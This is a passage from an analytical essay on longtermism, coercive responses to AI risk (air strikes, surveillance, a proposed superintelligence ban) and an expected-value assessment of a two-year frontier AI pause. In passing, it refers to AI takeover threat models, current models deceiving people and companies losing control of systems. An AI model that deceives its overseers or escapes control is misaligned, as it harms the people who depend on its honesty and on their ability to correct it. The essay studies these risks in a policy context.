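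Larger probabilities help against Pascal's mugging, but they strengthen the objection about drastic measures. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves 100 trillion lives in expectation, over 10,000 times the number of people alive today. The objection is less general than Belfield suggests, since the German case shows that counting future people can make an otherwise absurd massacre seem like a duty. His point about utilitarianism is stronger. Someone can care a great deal about the far future and still believe that killing innocent people is wrong, but that belief doesn't come from longtermism.

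### What writers and legislators have proposed

#### Pre-emption and surveillance

Torres traces the danger back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which Bostrom wanted states to keep pre-emptive action available as a last resort, for cases where doing nothing would probably lead to existential catastrophe. That condition rules out an attack over a one-in-a-million threat. The essay also describes "crisis instability", in which two rivals with new weapons each have an overriding incentive to strike first. A country with a reputation for attacking on suspicion would give its rivals this incentive.

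Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a more permanent kind of control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Closing physics departments would only have slowed the spread of the secret. In his optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed, and governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute anyone caught with these materials on the spot.

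The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake.
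- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require far more preventive policing and global governance. If the danger came from individuals with easy access to weapons of mass destruction, civilization would need real-time surveillance of everyone, in some cases before anyone invented the weapon.

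He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also says his analysis doesn't settle whether more surveillance or a more unified world order would be desirable, since other considerations matter too. Narrower measures could give partial protection. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines.

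Bostrom's argument does not depend on counting future generations. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He expects even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Belfield objects that Bostrom's proposed surveillance targets the wrong people. The existential risks humanity has faced so far came mostly from armed forces and large companies, and he expects the same of AI and new biotechnology. Watching every citizen would then do little good compared with its enormous drawbacks. This seems right for AI as long as training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, because inspectors can visit data centres without intruding on homes. The objection would be less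 convincing if small groups could build equally dangerous systems with a few chips.

#### A treaty backed by air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, called for an international ban on advanced AI in *TIME* in 2023. He wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He returned to the ban in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), proposing that countries gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Under his proposal, if North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, the great powers would warn it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the data centre with conventional weapons.

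Yudkowsky wants governments to state this threat plainly in advance, because wars often start when one country misjudges what another will fight over. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. He rejects any first use of nuclear weapons by the countries enforcing the ban.

Torres thinks this last distinction matters little if the result is a nuclear war anyway. Someone asked Yudkowsky on social media how many people could be allowed to die to prevent superhuman AI. He replied that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because humanity would still have a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres takes him to mean that the deaths of more than eight billion people would be acceptable.

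Anyone who is sure that AI would otherwise kill everybody can prefer a war with some survivors, even if they place no value on humanity's long-term future. The dispute over bombing a secret data centre is mostly about how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose bombing it carries a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, an expected loss of 50 million lives. If the data centre has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, bombing it saves 800 million present lives in expectation. If the chance is 0.1%, bombing it saves only eight million, so the strike does more harm than good to people now alive.

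A totalist would still favour the strike in the second case, because a 0.1% chance of extinction puts ten trillion future lives at stake. But that conclusion would reverse if a nuclear war had more than about a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Longtermism therefore makes the biggest difference when the threat is real but fairly unlikely, which is also when a mistaken attack is most probable.

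#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Democratic Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which relies on domestic criminal law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

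Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

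The sponsors don't defend these severe measures by counting future lives. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Casar appeals to "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", and Sanders cites recent cases in which companies lost control of their systems. Some AI company employees who support the bill do mention extinction. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path.

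The main objections concern the bill's breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. That reading of the list of precursors looks fair, since current models can deceive people. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

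Longtermists have reasons to share Marcus's objection because of the dangers of displacement and permanent stagnation. But the bill tells the government to seek international agreements, and a later Congress could repeal a "permanent" law. In September, Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance of passing a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### How high stakes multiply mistakes

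Suppose a strike on a suspected threat would kill *L* people, and the threat, if real, would destroy *N* future lives. In expectation, the strike saves more lives than it takes if the probability that it prevents the catastrophe is greater than *L*/*N*. For a strike that kills 1,000 people, the Earth-only estimate gives a threshold of 1 in 10 trillion, which no intelligence agency can distinguish from zero.

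Even good evidence produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose investigators test 10,000 suspicious computing sites, ten of which are dangerous. The test detects all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless sites, so about 100 of the 110 flagged sites are harmless. Inspecting all 110 would waste some time, but bombing them would kill people at 100 harmless sites. Yet each flagged site has a 9% chance of being dangerous, which is billions of times higher than the threshold.

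The president in Häggström's example looks much less rational if the same warning can come more than once. If she destroyed a country of 84 million people each time, about 95 warnings would be enough to kill everyone on Earth. The chance that any of those 95 plots would have succeeded is only about 1 in 10,000. As a general policy, then, acting on such warnings is far more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it. A longtermist can make this objection without giving up any of her values.

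It doesn't fully answer the example, though, because the president may be sure that no such warning will ever come again. Häggström suggested another practical reply, that destroying Germany would raise the risk of a wider nuclear war by more than one in a million. That is surely true, but he still worried about whether world leaders would understand it.

#### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes become even more likely when several people can each act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of them can take a drastic step, the person who takes it will probably be the one who most overestimates its benefits.

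Suppose eleven governments can each bomb a foreign data centre, and that doing so would be a disaster. Each government studies the question independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the attack would help. If any of them may act alone, there is a 43% chance that at least one attacks (1 − 0.95¹¹). If a majority must agree, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 170,000.

The second figure is too optimistic for real governments, because they often share intelligence and may all believe the same false report. A vote protects against independent mistakes but not shared ones. It can also block a helpful step if most of the governments are too cautious.

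The unilateralist's curse affects AI development too. If ten companies think a new system is too dangerous to build and an eleventh disagrees, the system gets built. Someone who refuses to bomb a data centre because she would be acting on her estimate alone should be equally troubled by a company that trains a dangerous model on its own judgment. In both cases, the curse is a reason to prefer rules that many people have agreed on and that bind everyone.

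#### People who were sure of a great end

Torres writes that utopian movements in history have repeatedly "left a trail of destruction behind them". A different example comes from Bostrom's own account of the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. They carried on after Germany's defeat, and the United States used the bomb on Japanese cities. Leo Szilard, whose warnings had helped start the American effort, argued without success for demonstrating the weapon over an unpopulated area. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the war.

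The scientists were not utopians, and their fear was reasonable. But the project continued after the reason for it was gone, and the people who had argued for it lost control over how the government used the result. The same could happen to people who persuade a government to use force against AI.

History shows that people's confidence in a great end is poor evidence that their means will serve it, since those who did terrible things for nothing were often as confident as those whose means worked. It doesn't show that great ends never justify harm. Most people think the Allies were right to fight Nazi Germany, even though millions died in the fighting.

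### Private violence

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He condemns the attack and says that leaders of the movement against superintelligence are begging their supporters not to be violent. People can want AI stopped simply because they fear for their own lives, so such an attack is not in itself evidence about what longtermism leads people to do.

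Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes lawful force from private violence. In a well-run state, lawful force comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by learning and following the rules. Someone who pays her taxes can expect the police to leave her alone. Private violence is unpredictable, and obeying the law doesn't protect people from it. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face lawful force, like everybody else, if he tries to build a superintelligence, but never private violence.

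He also argues that private violence could not stop AI. If one researcher or executive gave up, others would take over, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips instead. Halting 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He says desperation would not make violence work, just as killing puppies would not cure a child's cancer. In his view, only a ban that applies everywhere would work, and only states can impose one. He cites the effort to limit nuclear weapons, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated without setting up a world dictatorship.

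#### Objections to the line between state and private force

One reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but argued that the distinction between predictable and arbitrary force does not match the one between state and private force. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought King Charles I in the name of rules that the king was breaking. States can also be capricious, for example when officials choose whom to prosecute. Other readers mentioned the American revolutionaries, who took up arms against their government and won.

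The objection shows that force isn't legitimate just because a state uses it. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he is describing a "high-functioning ideal state" and admits that laws can be unjust. But the objection doesn't help justify attacking an AI executive, because the attacker isn't enforcing a public rule that the victim could have obeyed and is accountable to nobody for mistakes.

Yudkowsky's treaty is harder to justify, because a strike on a country that never signed would enforce a rule that country had not accepted. Even if its government had plenty of warning, a cleaner at the data centre might have had none. The strike would therefore be more like an act of war than the policing he compares it to, and it would need the kind of justification that wars need.

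#### Backlash and loss of trust

Claiming that violence would be futile isn't enough for a longtermist to reject it, because longtermists who argue for delay place a high value on even slightly more time. If an act lowered extinction risk by even one in a million, its expected benefit by the usual arithmetic would be ten billion lives. To reject violence on expected value grounds, a longtermist has to argue that it would raise the risk.

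*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence would increase the risk from AI. It would discredit everyone who warns about AI, and the Chinese government would probably refuse to deal with any movement linked to it, which could end the prospect of an international agreement. Companies would become more secretive, shut out independent auditors and treat employees who raised concerns as security threats. Frightened executives might speed up development. Careful researchers would avoid the field and leave it to people who worry less. Even someone who thinks extinction is 98% likely has a lot to lose, since a rise to 99% would halve humanity's chance of survival.

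These predictions are plausible, but the essay doesn't test them against past cases. One reader doubted that the whole movement would suffer, because radical environmental groups have done little damage to mainstream climate campaigns. Another pointed out that people who support violence are unlikely to say so in public, so an essay like this gets little criticism from the readers it most needs to persuade.

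Yudkowsky appeals to statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often than violent ones. A reader of his essay who had reviewed research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. The evidence that violence fails to help therefore seems better than the evidence that it backfires. Someone else objected that researchers may be reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence, and that successful violent groups can intimidate people into describing them favourably. None of the protests in those studies targeted superhuman AI.

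### Limits from within and from outside

Torres describes leaked minutes from an AI safety workshop in late 2022, in which someone listed killing AI researchers as a "strategy". Torres admits that it isn't clear how serious this was, and a line in workshop minutes is weak evidence that anyone intended harm. But the drawbacks Torres reports from the minutes are all about consequences. Participants noted that such acts could harm AI governance, and that the world would miss out on good things without AI.

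Truthdig also quotes Yudkowsky's answer when asked, hypothetically, whether he would have supported bombing a virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019. He thought there was roughly a 50% chance that the laboratory had killed a few million people. He wrote that if he could bomb it secretly, he probably would, and "then throw up a lot". If people were going to find out, he thought the damage to his credibility on AI would make it not worth doing. He was talking about a time machine, not proposing a plan, but his answer shows how a refusal based on consequences can disappear when the consequences change.

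Yudkowsky doesn't rely only on consequences. When people asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, he denied having said so and pointed to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues there that human brains evolved to find noble-sounding reasons for seizing power, so people should keep to rules against harming others even when breaking them seems best. This is still a limit from within, since it rests on how often people are wrong, but it is firm because being very confident doesn't exempt anyone from the rule.

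Häggström went further and concluded that some acts are absolutely forbidden, however much future value is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill also make exceptions for serious moral constraints. These limits come from outside the claim that the far future matters most, which does not itself explain why a president may not kill 84 million people for the future's sake.

Many people think it could be right to kill one innocent person to save a million, so they reject absolute constraints. But a constraint that can be overridden to save a fixed number of expected lives offers almost no protection against measures that reduce extinction risk. Suppose a government may kill innocent people only if it saves at least a million others for each person killed. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point, worth 100 trillion expected lives, would then permit it to kill 100 million people. A constraint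 can protect people from such measures only if it is absolute, or if possible future lives don't count towards the threshold.

Either kind of constraint would rule out the attack on Germany and leave room for a pause. A government that imposed a pause would be stopping developers from putting everyone at risk without their consent. People would die during the pause for lack of treatments that AI might have produced, but the government would not be killing them as a means of saving others. Police may stop an ambulance driver from speeding through a crowd, even if the patient dies and the driver would probably have hit nobody, but not if the chance of hitting anyone is one in a billion. By the same reasoning, a government's right to impose a pause depends on how much danger AI poses to the people it governs, and a larger estimate of future lives can't make up for a lack of evidence about that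 danger.

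## A worked assessment of a two-year pause

Suppose that the United States, China and every other country able to train frontier models agree to stop training them for two years, and enforce the agreement by permissible means. Companies may keep running their existing models and doing safety research. Inspectors check that nobody trains anything stronger, and training resumes after the two years.

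The AI Futures Project suggests the simplest rule for a pause, which is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. That leaves none for safety research, and an exemption for such research would be hard to police because much research improves both safety and capability. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so a company that misused the exemption to build stronger models would pay the full cost and share what it learned with its competitors. Some progress would continue anyway. Companies could build up training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models, so a two-year pause would probably gain less than two years of safety.

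Checking the agreement looks feasible if governments prepare for it. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the same group's Plan A, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Inspection hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. They write that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. That is less reassuring during a complete stop, when the open projects make no progress and a covert one could catch up even if it were slow. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, which would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

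Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that checks could allow the United States and China to cooperate more, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. This assessment assumes for now that the checks work.

### The combined inequality

Let *p* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe without the pause, and *q* the probability with it. As before, *w* is the value of the future after an AI takeover, relative to a human-led future. Let *c* be the share of later value that the pause costs, through lateness and through worse lock-in. If a human-led future without the pause has a value of 1, going ahead is worth

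*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

and pausing is worth

*q* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*) × *w*

Subtracting one from the other shows that the pause is better when

(*q* − *p*) × (1 − *w*) > *q* × *c*

When *w* is 0, the left side is what *Beyond Existential Risk* calls existential impact, and the right side is the trajectory impact with its sign reversed. The inequality assumes that takeover is the only existential catastrophe the pause affects, and that a takeover would be equally bad with or without the pause.

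Nearly all of *c* comes from the risk of lock-in, because a two-year delay is only 1 part in 500 million of the time for which Earth may stay habitable. A value of 1% could represent a 1 in 100 chance that the pause never ends and nearly everything of value is lost, or a 1 in 50 chance that the inspection regime grows into a government that permanently halves the value of the future.

### Six cases

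Every input in the table is illustrative. The last column gives the gain or loss as a percentage of the value of a human-led future.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *w* | *c* | Net effect of the pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 88% | 90% | 0 | 1% | +1.1% |
| No effect on lock-in | 88% | 90% | 0 | 0 | +2.0% |
| AI successors nearly as good as humans | 88% | 90% | 0.9 | 1% | −0.7% |
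| Displacement | 88% | 87.5% | 0 | 1% | −1.4% |
| Better lock-in | 88% | 90% | 0 | −1% | +2.9% |
| Good successors and better lock-in | 88% | 90% | 0.9 | −1% | +1.1% |

In the base case, going ahead is worth 0.88 and pausing is worth 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891. Pausing is better, but a 1% loss from lock-in cancels almost half of its gain in safety.

In the displacement case, inspections fail during the pause and less careful developers take the lead. The chance of survival falls by half a percentage point instead of rising by two. Nobody will know beforehand which case will occur. If the base case and the displacement case are the only possibilities, the pause is worth trying as long as the chance of displacement is below about 44%.

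Someone who thinks AI successors would be 90% as good as humans should care much more about lock-in than about takeover. With *w* at 0.9, the two-point rise in survival is worth 0.2% of the future, while a 1% change in lock-in is worth 0.9%. The last case in the table is as favourable to a pause as the base case, but for a different reason.

### What happens to the size of the future

If 100 trillion lives are still to come, the pause gains 1.1 trillion of them in the base case and loses 700 billion in the case with good successors. If 10²⁴ lives are to come, both figures are ten billion times larger, but neither changes sign. The size of the future doesn't determine whether the benefit of avoiding a takeover is greater than the harm of a bad lock-in, because it multiplies both by the same amount. The deaths of 124 million people during the pause would outweigh the gain in the base case only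 if the future held fewer than about 11 billion lives.

If lock-in is left out, a totalist could accept a two-year pause that raised the chance of survival by 1 in 70 million. But if lock-in is included and the pause reduces later value by 1%, it has to raise the chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than 600,000 times as much.

That brings the totalist's threshold within a factor of two of the threshold for a government that counts only people alive now, which is about 1.6 points. The two were previously about a million times apart. If the lock-in loss is 2%, the totalist needs 1.8 points, which is more than the government needs.

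### Where the disagreements enter

The next table changes one input of the base case at a time and gives the value at which the pause would break even.

| Input | Base case | Break-even value | Who would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in survival | 2 points | 0.9 points | Sceptics about AI risk or about pauses, downwards; people who fear takeover most, upwards |
| *w* | 0 | 0.55 | People who expect good AI successors |
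| *c* | 1% | 2.2% | People who fear dictatorship or permanent controls, upwards; people who expect better institutions, downwards |
| Existential risk in later centuries | Very low | About 36% a century | People who doubt that the time of perils will end |

#### The rise in survival

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of takeover between 7% and 75%, depending on the amount of political will to prevent it. Compared with that range, a two-point gain looks like a cautious estimate. But the plan with the lowest risk involves far more than a pause, and Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into plans that need much less political support.

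The AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, is also far more favourable than the base case. A policy that raised survival from 25% to 60% would be worthwhile even if it reduced later value by 58%. Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence for much longer, from 2030 to 2040. The extra years would add little to the loss from lateness. If they raised survival from 88% to 98%, they would justify a lock-in loss of up to about 10%, although they would also give any control apparatus more time to become entrenched.

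At the other extreme, Thorstad doubts that there is much AI risk to remove. If survival is already 99% likely, a pause that removed all remaining risk would only just make up for a 1% lock-in loss. He points out that such doubts also make other causes, such as poverty, global health and climate change, relatively more attractive.

Even people who accept the survey medians may find the benefits and costs of a pause closely balanced. Suppose the starting risk is 5%, safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, and it gets only its usual share of computing power. A two-year pause then removes about 19% of the later risk. That raises the chance of survival by at most about 0.9 percentage points, so a 1% loss from lock-in would outweigh the gain.

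#### The value of an AI-led future

Barnett disputes *w*, and changing it can make a totalist and a government concerned only with the living disagree about the pause. If *w* is 0.9, the totalist rejects the pause. The government may still want it, because cutting the risk of everyone dying by two percentage points saves 160 million present lives in expectation, against at most 124 million deaths during the pause. In that case, longtermism favours speeding ahead more than concern for the living does.

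Barnett would probably not accept the government's reason either. His figure of nearly a billion deaths per decade of delay implies nearly 200 million over two years, enough to outweigh the case for the pause. But he would accept a one-year delay for ten points and refuse a ten-year delay for one point, and a two-year pause for two points falls between these.

#### The effect on lock-in

Amodei fears that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first. That would affect *q* if those states were less careful, and *c* if they kept control of their AI but used it badly. He also believes that companies can build AI safely without a pause, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want the United States to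 resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Assessing a fixed two-year pause leaves out that flexibility, so it may undervalue his proposal.

Other possible side effects would also change *c* or *q*. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and more danger of a coup, which would raise *c*. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later when it would help more, which would lower *q*. A pause could also cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, and the resulting conflict could worsen both *c* and *q*.

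Barnett begins from a presumption of liberty, since imposing caution on a society usually requires coercion and restricts people's freedom to experiment. Those restrictions burden people living through the pause, but they count towards *c* only if they outlast it.

If the pause led to better permanent institutions, as MacAskill and Assadi think it could, *c* would be negative. Nobody has good evidence on whether *c* is positive or negative. This is the weakest point of the assessment, since moving *c* from 1% to −1% changes the result by nearly as much as the safety benefit.

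Some of these inputs also depend on each other. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the pause raises survival by four percentage points and *w* is 0. If it is easy, the pause doesn't affect survival and *w* is 0.9, because even systems that seized power would share many human values. The average rise is two points and the average *w* is 0.45. Using these averages in the inequality, with *c* at 1%, gives a gain of only 0.2%. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives 1.1%, because the pause raises survival only when alignment is hard, which is also when a takeover would be worst.

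### If later centuries stay dangerous

The size of the future cancels out only if the future is large enough to make present losses negligible. It may not be that large in Thorstad's constant-risk model. If existential risk stays at 20% a century and ten billion people live in each century, surviving the arrival of AI is worth 50 billion lives, or 20 billion if the risk is 50% a century. The table shows the base case recalculated at both rates, in millions of lives.

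| | Later risk of 20% a century | Later risk of 50% a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from higher survival | +1,000 | +400 |
| Loss from a later start | −180 | −180 |
| Loss from worse lock-in | −450 | −180 |
| Deaths during the pause | −124 | −124 |
| Net effect | +246 | −84 |

At 20%, the pause is still worthwhile, but deaths among people waiting for treatment reduce its net benefit by a third. They also mean that the next proposal would have to raise survival by 1.5 points to break even, compared with 0.9 when the future was vast. At 50%, the pause would save 40 million lives if nobody died waiting, but the deaths turn that gain into a net loss.

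Details that made no difference over a billion years can now change the result. The table assigns no value to the two years of the pause, although people would go on living and enjoying their lives. If those years are half as good as the years after AI arrives, the loss from a later start falls to 90 million, and the pause at 50% risk roughly breaks even. The figure of 124 million deaths is also an upper limit, and a realistic estimate of how quickly AI medicine would reach patients could matter as much as another percentage point of safety.

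### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

- **It counts lasting effects on one side only.** An advocate of delay might multiply a fall in takeover risk by 10¹⁶ lives and set only the deaths during the pause against it. An opponent might warn of an everlasting dictatorship while treating a takeover as a disaster for one generation.
- **It treats any delay as a reduction in risk.** Somebody has to say what researchers or governments will do with the time, and how much of it they will really get.
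- **It compares a best-case pause with a worst-case race.** Setting Greenblatt's 7% against his 75% would credit a pause with 68 points of safety, most of which depends on other measures. Comparing a leaky, badly enforced pause with a careful developer working alone is the same mistake in reverse.
- **It considers only a pause and full speed.** A pause can beat racing and still be worse than a limit on research computing power, a waiting period for new models or a longer international slowdown.
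- **It gives a verdict without showing what would overturn it.** In the base case, raising the lock-in loss from 1% to 2% cuts the net gain from 1.1% to 0.2%, and nobody knows which figure is closer.
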